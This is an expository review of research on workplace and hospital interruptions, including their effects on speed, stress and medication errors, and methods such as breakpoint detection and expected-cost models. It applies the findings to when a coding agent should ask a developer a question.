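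An agent's check-in probably resembles an instant message more than an e-mail. Participants answered instant messages faster partly because they felt that someone was waiting and partly because they expected to finish quickly. An agent that has stopped working is also waiting. But if its question appears in a list with the results of three other jobs, the developer may look through those too, as these employees did with their inboxes.

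### How quickly office workers start again

The minutes in the field studies and the seconds in the laboratory measure different things, so we might expect short resumption lags in real offices too. Tanaka, Taatgen and colleagues (2014) found them in *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment*, which recorded more than 930 hours of ordinary computer work by 16 office workers. From time to time, a dialogue box asked how interruptible the person was at that moment, on a scale from 1 (absolutely uninterruptible) to 5 (absolutely interruptible). After the person closed the box, the software timed how long they took to do anything in the next window.

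Some dialogue boxes appeared as a worker switched between applications, a moment that earlier researchers had treated as a breakpoint. Others appeared when the worker had used one application for more than five minutes. Workers took 3.8 seconds to act after a box that appeared at a switch and 4.6 seconds after the others. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people resume faster if the interruption comes at a breakpoint. However, people took 3.6 seconds to act after an ordinary switch with no dialogue box, so most of the 3.8 seconds was not due to the interruption.

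The workers' own ratings gave the opposite result. They took 3.8 seconds on average to act again when they had called themselves absolutely uninterruptible, compared with 4.5 seconds after a rating of 4 and 4.3 seconds after a rating of 5. The difference was much larger in a smaller set of recordings from 11 students. Lags were longer after moments that people considered convenient, but they should have been shorter if the lag measures mental cost.

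Tanaka and colleagues suggest that motivation is responsible. Someone concentrating on a deadline hurries back to work, while someone who doesn't mind an interruption has no reason to rush. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but it is plausible. If they are right, the resumption lag is a misleading guide to when an agent should ask. If the developer takes five seconds to go back to her proposal, the question may have bothered her less than if she had gone back in three.

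The study is a limited test of longer interruptions. Giving a rating takes a moment and leaves little to think about afterwards. The first keystroke counted even if it was in a different document from the one the worker had left. Tanaka and colleagues also describe the interrupted work as not very demanding on memory, so the workers may have had little to reconstruct.

### Faster work and more stress

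If interrupted people can hurry to make up for lost time, measuring time alone will miss some of the harm an interruption does. The best-known evidence for this is a 2008 experiment by Mark and colleagues. The 48 participants, most of them students at German universities, played a human resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. They had to answer sets of 12 e-mails as quickly, correctly and politely as possible, using a fact sheet. In a typical e-mail, the sender asked where to find more information about internships.

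Each participant answered one set without interruptions and two sets with them. An experimenter in another room, playing the participant's supervisor, phoned or sent an instant message with a question roughly every two minutes. The questions in one interrupted set concerned human resources, such as how many employees were in the department that day, while those in the other concerned unrelated topics, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party of 240. The order of the conditions varied among participants, so practice can't explain the differences. After each set, participants rated their workload on 20-point scales.

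| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the e-mails | 22.77 min | 20.31 min | 20.60 min |
| Words per e-mail | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Mental workload | 10.0 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

Interrupted participants spent about 10 percent less time on the e-mails, made no more errors and were just as polite, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues explain that people who expect to lose time to interruptions compensate by working faster and writing less, and that they find the extra pace stressful.

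The interrupted participants worked faster, but the times in the table exclude the interruptions themselves. There were probably about ten interruptions in each set, and participants saved at most about two and a half minutes, or 15 seconds per interruption. If the average telephone call or exchange of messages lasted longer than that, the interrupted participants took longer overall.

Interrupted participants also wrote slightly less. Based on the averages in the table, participants wrote about 16.6 words a minute without interruptions, 17.2 when the questions were on the same topic, and 17.6 when they were on other topics. Speed therefore increased by only about 4 to 6 percent, and shorter e-mails account for a good part of the time saved. It is hard to say whether the shorter e-mails were worse, because the experimenters counted spelling mistakes and polite phrases but did not ask the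 recipients whether the answers were helpful.

The experimenters also did not time how fast people worked directly after each interruption. Participants may have slowed down for a few seconds every time, as people do in laboratory tasks, then more than made up the time before the next call. Mark and colleagues mention this possibility, which would reconcile their result with the resumption lags that other researchers have measured. In contrast to Mark and colleagues, Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, found that interruptions made the task take longer but did not affect stress, pressure or flow. People may therefore compensate in some tasks and not in others.

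It is easy to hurry through routine e-mails, since someone who knows the answer can leave out a sentence and type faster. The developer could probably do the same with a list of delivery dates, but not when working out whether the project is feasible at the price she has promised. People may also not keep up the faster pace for long. The participants worked with interruptions for about 20 minutes at a time, and Mark and colleagues could not say whether people would get used to them over a longer period or become more and more stressed.

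The stress scores also call for caution. They rose by a little over two points but stayed below the middle of the scale. The person interrupting was supposedly the participant's boss, and a call from one's boss every two minutes can be stressful because it feels like supervision, regardless of its effect on concentration. A coding agent has no authority over the developer, although she may feel some pressure to reply when she knows it has stopped. Most agents also ask far less often than every two minutes, so the experiment is more relevant to an agent that requests permission for every command than to one that asks about a time zone once in an afternoon.

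Questions about human resources were no less disruptive than questions about hot dogs. The office workers of 2005 welcomed interruptions about the work they were doing, but the supervisor's questions shared only a general topic with the e-mails and did not help anyone answer them. They are more like a question about a different part of the developer's software than one about the code she is reading. So an agent should not assume that she will find a question easy to handle just because it concerns the same project.

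People who scored higher on openness to new experiences finished the interrupted sets faster. So did people with a stronger need for structure, which the experimenters had not expected. Together the two traits explained 14 percent of the variation in time, too little for an agent to predict from a personality test how well a particular user will handle interruptions.

### Stress ratings, heart rate and cortisol

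Ratings are self-reported, so they may be influenced by what participants think the experimenter expects. Someone who has just taken ten calls from a pretend supervisor can guess why they are being asked about stress. Physiological measurements avoid this problem but have others.

Mark, Voida and Cardello (2012), in *A Pace Not Dictated by Electrons*, cut 13 employees off from e-mail for five working days and had them wear heart rate monitors. Without e-mail, the employees switched between windows less often and stayed longer in each one, and their heart rate variability indicated less stress. The study is valuable because the participants were doing their real jobs. But along with the interruptions, they were spared requests, bad news and the work of replying, any of which could have raised their stress. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the relief came from having fewer alerts.

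An experiment in Zurich separated the two better. In *The effects of acute work stress and appraisal on psychobiological stress responses in a group office environment* (2020), Kerr, Naegelin and colleagues had 90 people do clerical work in mock offices of an insurance company. One group only worked, a second also faced the social strain of competing for a promotion, and a third faced the same competition while receiving chat messages from superiors who urgently wanted information. The researchers measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, in saliva samples from all three groups.

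In Zurich, the group with chat messages released almost twice as much cortisol as the group with only the competition, yet its members reported less stress and a better mood. Those ratings conflict with the 2008 experiment, in which people reported more stress when someone interrupted them.

Cortisol helps the body make energy available, and its level can rise when people exert themselves as well as when they are distressed. Kerr and colleagues suggest that the additional cortisol may have helped the interrupted group cope, which would explain the better mood. They also consider it possible that the messages took people's minds off the competition. If so, the ratings would be little guide to how people experience interruptions on an ordinary day, when there is no threat to be distracted from. No group in the experiment received messages without the competition, so we can't tell from the results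 which explanation is right.

An agent's designer can learn different things from self-reports and cortisol. If a developer says that the agent's questions annoy her, that is good evidence that she will turn them off or switch to another agent, whatever her cortisol level. A raised cortisol level could be a sign of effort she hasn't noticed, which might tire her if it continued day after day. It can't show which question caused the rise, because cortisol takes many minutes to peak and varies with the time of day. None of these studies followed the same people for months, so whether frequent small interruptions damage health is still a guess.

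## Interruptions and medication errors in hospitals

A nurse who injects the wrong dose after an interruption can't take it back, while an office worker can usually correct a mistake before it harms anyone. Medication errors are also easier to count than mistakes in most office work, because researchers can compare what a nurse gave with the prescription in the patient's chart. Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher in Sydney, and her colleagues used this method in the best-known studies of interruptions in hospitals.

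### Nurses giving medicines

For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), Westbrook and colleagues observed 98 nurses on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals. Over 505 hours, the nurses gave 4,271 medicines to 720 patients. Observers followed each nurse from preparation to bedside and recorded every interruption and every *procedural failure*, such as not checking the patient's identity. Researchers later compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find *clinical errors*, such as a wrong drug or dose.

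Each interruption was associated with a relative increase of 12.1 percent in procedural failures and 12.7 percent in clinical errors. For example, if nurses make a clinical error with about 25 of every 100 medicines given without interruption, they would make one with about 28 of every 100 given with one interruption. Errors also became more serious with more interruptions. Westbrook and colleagues estimated the risk of a major error at 2.3 percent for a medicine given without interruption and 4.7 percent for one given with four interruptions.

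The published counts give a less tidy picture. Subtracting the uninterrupted medicines from the totals gives the middle row of this table.

| Interruptions | Medicines | With a procedural failure | With a clinical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,005 | 69.6% | 25.3% |
| One or more | 2,266 | 78.6% | 24.7% |
| Exactly three | 175 | 84.6% | 38.9% |

Procedural failures rose with interruptions, but nurses made clinical errors about as often with interrupted medicines as with uninterrupted ones. The clinical error rate was much higher only for the few medicines interrupted several times. The 12.7 percent increase comes from a statistical model that adjusted for differences between hospitals and between nurses, not from a simple comparison, so it depends on how well the model made interrupted and uninterrupted medicines comparable.

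### Doctors prescribing in an emergency department

Westbrook, Raban and colleagues examined an earlier step, writing the prescription, in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue and working memory capacity* (2018). Observers shadowed 36 doctors in one Sydney emergency department for 120 hours. They recorded multitasking (doing two things at once) separately from interruptions, in which the doctor switched tasks. A pharmacist who did not know when the interruptions had occurred then checked the 239 medication orders that 28 of the doctors wrote.

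The pharmacist found 208 errors, of which 181 were legal or procedural, such as an unapproved abbreviation. The other 27 were clinical. One doctor ordered metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, for a patient whose Parkinson's disease made it unsuitable. Another ordered thyroxine in milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousand times the right dose. The reviewers rated 94 percent of all the errors as minor or insignificant.

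The doctors also took a working memory test, in which they checked sums while memorising letters, and reported how much they had slept. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the number of errors per order, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Factor | Legal or procedural errors | Clinical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted while prescribing | 1.08 (0.77–1.51) | 2.82 (1.23–6.49) |
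| Multitasked while prescribing | 1.86 (1.35–2.56) | 1.91 (0.79–4.65) |
| Slept less than usual | 1.33 (0.76–2.30) | 16.44 (4.84–55.81) |
| Ten more points on the 75-point memory test | 0.81 (0.76–0.87) | 0.81 (0.71–0.92) |

Interrupted doctors made almost three times as many clinical errors but barely more procedural ones. Westbrook and colleagues suggest this is because choosing the right drug takes concentration, while a practised doctor writes abbreviations almost automatically. That agrees with laboratory findings that interruptions impair performance more on complex tasks. But nurses' procedural failures rose with interruptions, so interruptions can affect routine steps too.

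The estimated effects of multitasking on procedural errors (1.86) and clinical errors (1.91) are nearly the same, though only the first reached statistical significance. The second is less certain because there were so few clinical errors, so the study gives no good reason to think that multitasking leaves clinical decisions unharmed.

The small number of clinical errors also makes the sleep result hard to take at face value. The model estimated ten effects from 27 errors, and doctors reported below-average sleep in only 11 observation sessions. One or two tired doctors with several errors each could have produced much of the sixteenfold increase. The estimate for interruptions has the same weakness, and its confidence interval runs from a 23 percent increase to a more than sixfold increase.

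### Busy moments and difficult patients

Even if interruptions did no harm, observers could find more errors around them, because some conditions lead to both. On a bad morning, the telephone rings more often and relatives have more questions. The nurse is also behind with her round and hurrying, so she would make more mistakes even if nobody interrupted her.

Difficult prescriptions create a similar problem because they take longer, which leaves more time for someone to interrupt. The emergency doctors were interrupted 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. At that rate, a doctor can expect 0.16 interruptions during a one-minute order and 0.78 during a five-minute order. If doctors also get the five-minute orders wrong more often, errors will rise with interruptions even if the interruptions don't cause them.

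Westbrook and colleagues tried to allow for this in 2018 by measuring the department's ratio of patients to doctors, weighted towards urgent cases. The ratio did not predict errors, but it describes the whole department and can't show that one doctor had the most confusing patient of the day. The researchers also recorded the doctor's experience and the patient's age, which help a little but don't measure how hard a particular decision was.

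Rafferty and Franklin reviewed the evidence in *Interruptions in medication administration* (2017) and wrote that a direct causal link between interruptions and medication errors "remains to be proven". Later work has not settled the question. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (2026), a systematic review, found that interruptions were associated with heavier mental workload and delayed tasks, but only one of its studies reported more task errors. The studies also did not consistently measure the mental processes thought to link interruptions to errors.

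Researchers can avoid this problem by staging the interruptions themselves. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* (2014), Prakash and colleagues had nurses check and give chemotherapy drugs in a simulated clinic. Significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted than when left alone. Sixteen of 18 interrupted nurses made errors checking the volume of a drug in a syringe, compared with 11 of 19 after the researchers introduced measures to prevent such errors. The experiment is better evidence that interruptions cause errors, though its very high error rates suggest that the test was harder than an ordinary ward round. Westbrook and colleagues also describe a simulated operation in which every anaesthetist who immediately responded to an interruption then failed to check a blood product before transfusing it.

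*Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (2022), however, reports three experiments in which interruptions had no demonstrable effect on how doctors diagnosed cases. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A nurse checking a medicine follows a series of steps, and if interrupted can lose her place and skip or repeat one, as students did in the UNRAVEL task. A diagnosis depends more on a connected account of the patient, which may be easier to resume. This explanation is speculative, but it is a reason not to apply an error rate from one clinical task to another.

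### Vests that say "do not interrupt"

If interruptions cause errors, hospitals should be able to prevent some by keeping people away from nurses handling medicines. Some hospitals have these nurses wear brightly coloured vests to discourage interruptions. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, tested the vests as part of a wider programme on eight wards of a hospital in Adelaide. Four randomly chosen wards received the vests, reminders, education for staff and patients, and advice on how to divert interruptions. The other four carried on as usual.

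Before the trial, nurses were interrupted 57 times per 100 medicines, and 88 percent of these interruptions were unrelated to the medicine they were handling. On the wards where nurses wore vests, unrelated interruptions fell from 50 to 34 per 100 medicines. Westbrook and colleagues estimated a reduction of 15 per 100 after allowing for changes on the other wards. The nurses found the vests hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48 percent of survey respondents wanted them to become hospital policy.

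The trial did not measure errors, but the 2010 study allows a rough estimate. Fifteen fewer interruptions per 100 medicines is 0.15 per medicine. If each interruption really raised clinical errors by 12.7 percent, the vests would reduce those errors by about 1.9 percent, preventing roughly one error per 200 medicines. That might be worthwhile in a large hospital, where nurses give thousands of medicines a day, but only a very large trial could detect it.

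A later French trial, *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (Berdot, Vilfaillot et al., 2021), did measure errors. The researchers randomly assigned hospital units to use vests or continue as before, and analysed results from 29 of them. Posters at the entrances of the units with vests asked patients and relatives not to interrupt unless it was urgent. The pharmacists who identified errors did not know which units had vests.

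| | Vests, before | Vests, during | No vests, before | No vests, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines with an error | 4.9% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Medicines with an interruption | 13.4% | 15.0% | 23.8% | 20.8% |

The vests made no detectable difference to either. Nurses wore them for 90 percent of the medicines observed, so low use alone doesn't explain the result. Unlike the Adelaide programme, the French one didn't tell nurses how to deal with people who interrupted anyway. More than a quarter of the nurses who answered a survey thought the vest had made people interrupt them more often.

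This trial doesn't show whether reducing interruptions prevents errors, because the vests did not reduce interruptions. Berdot and colleagues had also planned the trial to detect a 45 percent fall in errors, a figure they took from a study of barcode scanners. Vests can prevent only the errors that interruptions cause, while a scanner can catch the wrong drug whatever caused the mistake.

During the French trial, nurses in the two groups combined made an error with 6.9 percent of the interrupted medicines and 6.5 percent of the others. Berdot and colleagues found no significant association between interruptions and errors. They counted different errors from Westbrook's team, leaving out medicines given at the wrong time, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But an effect that appears on some wards and not on others is a poor basis for a general figure.

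*Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* (2023), a review, cites much more favourable figures for vests, a 75 percent reduction in interruptions and a 66 percent reduction in errors. These match the results of a study by Verweij and colleagues. Berdot and colleagues point out that this study compared wards before and after the vests were introduced, without a control group. Anything else that changed in those months could have contributed. Many of the errors in the study were also failures to identify the patient or to record a medicine correctly, which the French trial did not count.

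Hospitals may also struggle to keep such a programme going. According to the 2023 review, people can slip back into old habits, and some programmes ended because staff feared patients would take the vests to mean they shouldn't "bother" the nurses. In *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates* (2024), a study of intensive care for newborns, only 4.8 percent of nurses complied with a vest rule even though the annual nursing audit checked for it.

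### Interruptions that prevent harm

The fear of discouraging patients from speaking up was reasonable. Berdot and colleagues cite a study in which surgical patients said that nurses' red tabards kept them from raising urgent matters. An observer counting interruptions would record an improvement even if the count fell because patients were not reporting symptoms such as chest pain.

Some interruptions prevent an error in the task they interrupt. Suppose a nurse is about to give penicillin, and a colleague who knows the patient is allergic stops her. She loses her place in the medication round, but the patient avoids a dangerous reaction. Other interruptions bring news of something more urgent. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a heart tracing showing that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack.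 An emergency doctor should look at it at once, even if she is listening to a student describe another patient. In the simulation, doctors who had to switch tasks in this way read the tracings no less accurately.

These cases complicate the Adelaide trial's distinction between related and unrelated interruptions. A question about another patient's lunch and a shout that another patient has stopped breathing are both unrelated to the medicine the nurse is handling. Westbrook and colleagues are probably right that there is considerable scope for removing unnecessary interruptions, but whether an interruption is necessary depends on what would happen if the person interrupting waited, not on whether it relates to the current task.

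Protective interruptions also distort the statistics. When the colleague stops the nurse in time, the observer records an interruption and no error, which makes disruptive interruptions look safer than they are. If the colleague speaks up just after the nurse has given the penicillin, the observer records both an interruption and an error, although the error came first. A study that doesn't record who interrupted and why will count these cases together with phone calls that made a nurse forget a dose.

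*Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks* (2023) found more errors and near errors where interruptions were more frequent, but nurses were able to correct 68 percent of the errors themselves. A count of interruptions doesn't distinguish errors that a nurse notices on the screen, which take her some time to fix, from errors that reach the patient, which may do far more harm.

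Westbrook and colleagues argued in 2018 that blanket attempts to reduce interruptions are likely to be ineffective and sometimes unsafe. They recommended preventing needless interruptions, for instance by putting information where colleagues can find it without asking, and moving demanding work to quieter places. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* (2025) also favours separate rooms for preparing medicines, because about half of the interruptions it recorded occurred in the preparation area. A closed door can also keep out warnings, so staff need a way to reach the nurse in an emergency.

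A large fall in the number of interruptions may therefore be good or bad. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2025), a systematic review, describes a programme after which interruptions fell from 17.3 to 9.1 per medication round. The drop probably helped the nurses if the interruptions that stopped were mostly idle conversation, but if they included a colleague's warning about an allergy, the harm to one patient may have outweighed that benefit.

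## Systems that choose when to interrupt

An agent with a question about time zones can decide whether and when to ask it. It could show the developer the question immediately or wait a minute until she finishes her paragraph. A person or another system could choose the moment instead.

### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four arrangements. An *immediate* interruption appears at once, and the person has to deal with it. In a *negotiated* interruption, the software signals that a message is waiting, and the person decides whether and when to respond. In a *mediated* one, a second program monitors the person's activity and picks the moment. A *scheduled* interruption comes only at times fixed in advance. The agent's question would be immediate if it blocked the developer's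 screen, negotiated if it waited behind a small icon, mediated if her operating system held it back while she typed, and scheduled if all questions came on the hour.

The 36 participants played a video game in which diplomats jump from an embassy and Marines run with a stretcher to catch them. Each diplomat had to bounce at three different places to be safe, and 59 jumped in each four-and-a-half-minute round, so several were usually in the air. In the same round, 80 small matching tasks appeared at random moments, hiding the game while the diplomats kept falling. In each task, the participant saw a coloured shape and chose which of two others matched it, sometimes by colour and sometimes by shape.

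In the immediate version, every matching task appeared as soon as it arrived. In the negotiated version, the screen flashed for 0.15 seconds and the participant pressed a key when ready. In the mediated version, software counted the diplomats in the air and held the matching tasks while there were many, unless the queue grew too long. The scheduled version released the queue every 25 seconds. Except in the negotiated version, participants had to clear the whole queue before they could see the game again.

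McFarlane used nine measures of performance, including the numbers of diplomats saved, wrong matches and matches never done, and the time from a matching task's arrival to its completion. He also asked participants which version they preferred. The table gives his main results. Where two methods share a cell, he found no significant difference between them.

| Goal | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
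| Few key presses per diplomat saved | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
| Few switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Few wrong matches | All but immediate | Immediate |
| Few matches left undone | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Prompt matches | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Participants' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

No method was best on every measure because some of the goals conflict. A participant who waits for a quiet moment in the game saves more diplomats, but this delays the matching tasks, and some are still in the queue when the round ends. McFarlane recommends negotiation as the best general solution, except where small delays in starting the interrupting task are critical.

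Scheduled interruptions probably did poorly in large part because of this particular schedule. With 80 matching tasks in 270 seconds, about seven were waiting at the end of each 25-second interval, and the participant had to do them all with the game hidden. Longer gaps and a task that could be paused might have given a different result.

Seventeen participants preferred negotiation, but nine ranked it third or last. People tended to save the most diplomats with the method they liked best, which is an argument for letting users choose. But their ratings of their own ability to handle interruptions did not predict how well they did. McFarlane concluded that people are better at comparing designs than at judging one in isolation.

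Two differences between the game and the developer's afternoon make immediate questions look better for her than they did in the experiment. Her proposal stays as it is while she answers the agent, whereas the diplomats kept falling, so an immediate interruption should do less damage to her work than it did to the players' game. The agent may also be unable to continue until she answers, whereas delaying a matching task held up nothing else. But the question about time zones takes much more thought than matching shapes, which is a reason to let her pick the moment.

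Negotiating also takes effort, because the developer has to decide whether to respond each time the icon appears. McFarlane cites earlier work in which users sometimes preferred immediate interruptions because negotiating wasn't worth the effort. A mediator would make that decision for her, but she might then have to monitor the mediator.

People who can choose when to respond to an interruption often pick sensible moments. In *Multitasking and monotasking* (2010), participants worked through e-mails while chat messages arrived, half during high mental workload and half during low. They could put the messages off, and 94 percent of their switches to the chat came during periods of lower workload. The students with the disc puzzle were less patient, perhaps because they could never finish it before switching and so had less to gain by waiting.

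### Waiting for a breakpoint

A mediator needs a rule for telling good moments to interrupt from bad ones, and one possible rule is to wait for a breakpoint. Bailey and Konstan (2006) tested this in *On the need for attention-aware systems* with 50 participants, who did short computer tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, counting words in a table, answering questions about a passage and filling in a registration form. Most tasks took about half a minute.

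Every participant also did twelve interrupting tasks of about 20 seconds each. In some, they read a news summary and chose a headline for it, and in others they decided whether to buy or sell a share. These interruptions came about halfway through a main task for half the participants and between main tasks for the other half. Both groups therefore had the same amount of work, which had not been true of some earlier experiments on interruptions and anxiety.

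| | Interrupted during tasks | Interrupted between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per task | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Annoyance (1 to 25) | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session (scale of 20 to 80) | 11.7 | 6.3 |

Interruptions annoyed people more when the task was harder. Participants rated an interruption in the middle of adding numbers at 17.2, compared with 6.8 for one in the middle of a registration form. Difficulty mattered even when the interruption came between tasks. One participant in that group said they wanted a break after a hard task before doing anything else. So it may be better to wait briefly after a task ends before interrupting.

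Unexpectedly, participants in the first group, who had the doubled error rate, made no more errors on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. Their error rate was higher on both. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption keep some attention in reserve for it, which leaves less for the task. If so, a developer who knows that her agent may ask something at any moment could make more mistakes even in an hour when it asks nothing.

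Waiting for a breakpoint clearly made people less annoyed and more accurate in this experiment, but it may not have saved them any time overall. Bailey and Konstan report that interrupted tasks took between 3 and 27 percent longer than uninterrupted ones, depending on the type. That comparison is within the group interrupted during tasks, whose members took 29.2 seconds on average for an uninterrupted task, 33.6 when a news summary interrupted it and 32.2 when a share decision did. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent on the main tasks. Participants interrupted during a task also finished the interruptions faster than the other group, by 4.1 seconds for news summaries and 3.1 seconds for share decisions. That difference was only borderline significant, but it is about as large as the time they lost on the main task.

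Bailey and Konstan knew when each task ended because they had designed it, but a program monitoring a developer who is writing a proposal must infer when the task ends. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a system that tries to do this and distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint. For a programmer, a *coarse* breakpoint might be a switch from programming to a music player, a *medium* one a move from one source file to another, and a *fine* one the moment between editing code and compiling it.

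To notify the user, an application sends Oasis a request specifying the type of breakpoint to wait for and the longest acceptable wait. Oasis keeps a record of the past 30 seconds of mouse, keyboard and window activity, along with events from the application in use, such as adding a shape to a diagram. Every few seconds, a statistical model classifies that record as one of the three types of breakpoint or as none. When a suitable breakpoint occurs, Oasis signals the application to show the notification. If the time limit runs out first, the notification appears anyway.

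An application can also ask for the coarsest breakpoint within its time limit. Suppose Oasis detects a medium breakpoint with 50 seconds left. It looks up how long users have usually gone from a medium breakpoint to the next coarse one and calculates

probability of a coarse breakpoint in time = (gaps of 50 seconds or less) / (all such gaps)

If the probability is below a set threshold, Oasis releases the notification now. Otherwise it waits.

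Detecting the breakpoints proved difficult. Iqbal and Bailey trained their models on recordings of six people programming or drawing diagrams, in which observers had marked the breakpoints. On six new people, the software's locations matched the users' for only 43 percent of breakpoints in programming and 40 percent in diagram editing. It was worse at distinguishing the three types. Models that ignored the type found 59 percent of the breakpoints in programming and 52 percent in diagram editing. These last two figures measure *recall*, the share of real breakpoints found, and not how often the software detected a breakpoint where there was none.

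Iqbal and Bailey then tested the simpler models on 16 students, who spent about two hours freely designing a leisure space or programming image filters. Each student received 16 notifications, half useful for the task and half of general interest. Some appeared at once and others at the next breakpoint of any type. Waiting for a breakpoint delayed notifications by about 90 seconds on average, but it reduced students' frustration by 20 percent and the time they took to acknowledge a notification by 25 percent. Iqbal and Bailey also timed how long students took to resume their work, but they mention no improvement there among their main findings.

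For an agent, the 90-second delay matters more than the faster reaction. If the developer would normally take 20 seconds to acknowledge a question, a 25 percent reduction saves five seconds, so an agent that cannot continue without her answer still loses 85. In return, she is less irritated. That is a good trade if the agent has other work to do, and perhaps even if it doesn't, since her time is usually worth more than the agent's.

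The students wanted notifications relevant to their work at a fine or medium breakpoint, while they still had the work in mind, and other notifications after they had left it. An agent might follow the same rule. A question about the code a developer is editing would come at the next small pause, while an unrelated one about the sales report would wait until the user had put the proposal aside. Coarse breakpoints can be a long way off, though. Iqbal and Bailey recommend holding a notification for up to 659 seconds, or about 11 minutes, to give it a reasonable chance of reaching the best breakpoint available.

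### Predicting whether someone is busy

Oasis does not estimate how busy the user is between breakpoints. Other researchers have tried to predict *interruptibility*, a person's readiness for an interruption, at any moment. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues point out in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* that someone who looks into a colleague's office can usually tell quickly whether it is a good time to talk, but computers generally can't.

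The group, based at Carnegie Mellon University, began by simulating sensors. They recorded sound and video in offices and had people note from the recordings what a sensor might have detected, such as whether somebody was talking. The office workers reported at random times how interruptible they were. Models used the notes to predict these reports and were right about 78 percent of the time. A model adjusted to avoid unwanted interruptions did so in 90 percent of its predictions.

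An accuracy of 78 percent means little unless we know how often people are busy. If office workers were uninterruptible 30 percent of the time, a system that always interrupted would be right 70 percent of the time. The adjusted model is more informative because one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Holding back a notification the developer would have welcomed causes a short delay, while releasing one in the middle of a difficult paragraph may make her lose the paragraph. A cautious model holds back more welcome notifications so that it releases fewer at bad moments.

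Fogarty, Hudson and Lai later showed that real sensors were accurate enough to replace the notes. *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, Fogarty's summary of his research, reports that models using only an ordinary laptop, with no additional sensors, recognised the situations people rated "Highly Non-Interruptible" significantly better than human observers did. A close colleague may know things these observers did not, such as that a developer always frowns at her screen. Still, the comparison suggests that software could be accurate enough to be useful without cameras in every office.

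Activity in the editor may be enough to estimate when a programmer can be interrupted. Fogarty, Ko and colleagues (2005) logged low-level events in a development environment while programmers worked on a realistic task, and used the logs to build a model of interruptibility. A coding agent that runs inside the developer's editor could in principle use the same evidence. The editor's logs would not help while she writes her proposal in a different program, so the agent would then need an estimate from the operating system or from a mediator such as Oasis.

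These results held in real offices, but they show only that a model can predict what people say about themselves, not that people work better when software acts on the predictions. Tanaka's office workers went back to work fastest after interruptions at moments they had called uninterruptible, so people's ratings may not match how quickly they resume work.

### Putting a price on a bad moment

Whether to interrupt the developer depends on the message as well as on whether she is probably busy. A message about a fire justifies a great deal of disruption, and a newsletter almost none. To weigh a message's value against the disruption, a system needs both in the same unit, and Horvitz and Apacible used money in *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*.

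These systems start from the possible states of the user's attention. For each state, the user says how many dollars she would pay to avoid a particular kind of disruption. The payment is hypothetical. It expresses how much she minds the disruption in a unit that software can compare with other costs and benefits. *Bayesphone* (2005) applies this method to telephone calls. Users mark the meetings in their calendars as having a high, medium or low cost of interruption, and say what they would pay to avoid a ringing phone at each level.

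The software can't observe the user's state directly, so it estimates a probability for each from the evidence. Horvitz and Apacible used activity on the computer, analysis of sounds and images, and entries in online calendars. The *expected cost of interruption* is the cost of interrupting now, averaged over the states the person may be in:

ECI = Σ p(Aⱼ | E) × C(D, Aⱼ)

where *Aⱼ* is one of the possible states of attention, *p(Aⱼ | E)* is its probability given the evidence *E*, and *C(D, Aⱼ)* is the amount the user would pay to avoid disruption *D* in that state.

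Suppose the developer would pay $4 to avoid an agent's question while concentrating hard, $1 while doing routine work, and 10 cents between tasks. She has been typing steadily for ten minutes, and the software estimates a probability of 0.5 that she is concentrating hard, 0.3 that she is doing routine work, and 0.2 that she is between tasks.

ECI = 0.5 × $4 + 0.3 × $1 + 0.2 × $0.10 = $2.32

Then she saves the document and opens her calendar, and the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The expected cost falls to 76 cents. Waiting for that moment would save her $1.56 worth of disruption, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. These amounts are invented, but they illustrate how the chance of a costly state can account for most of the expected cost. In the first calculation, $2.00 of the $2.32 comes from the chance that she is concentrating hard.

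The calculation depends on how accurate the dollar amounts are. People can name a price easily enough, but McFarlane's participants were far better at ranking the four methods than at rating themselves or a single method on a scale, and naming a dollar amount is that kind of rating. The amount also depends on how much money a person has, so it is safer to compare one user's prices with each other than with another user's. A user who says she would pay $4 to avoid a question also does not necessarily lose $4 worth of work when it arrives.

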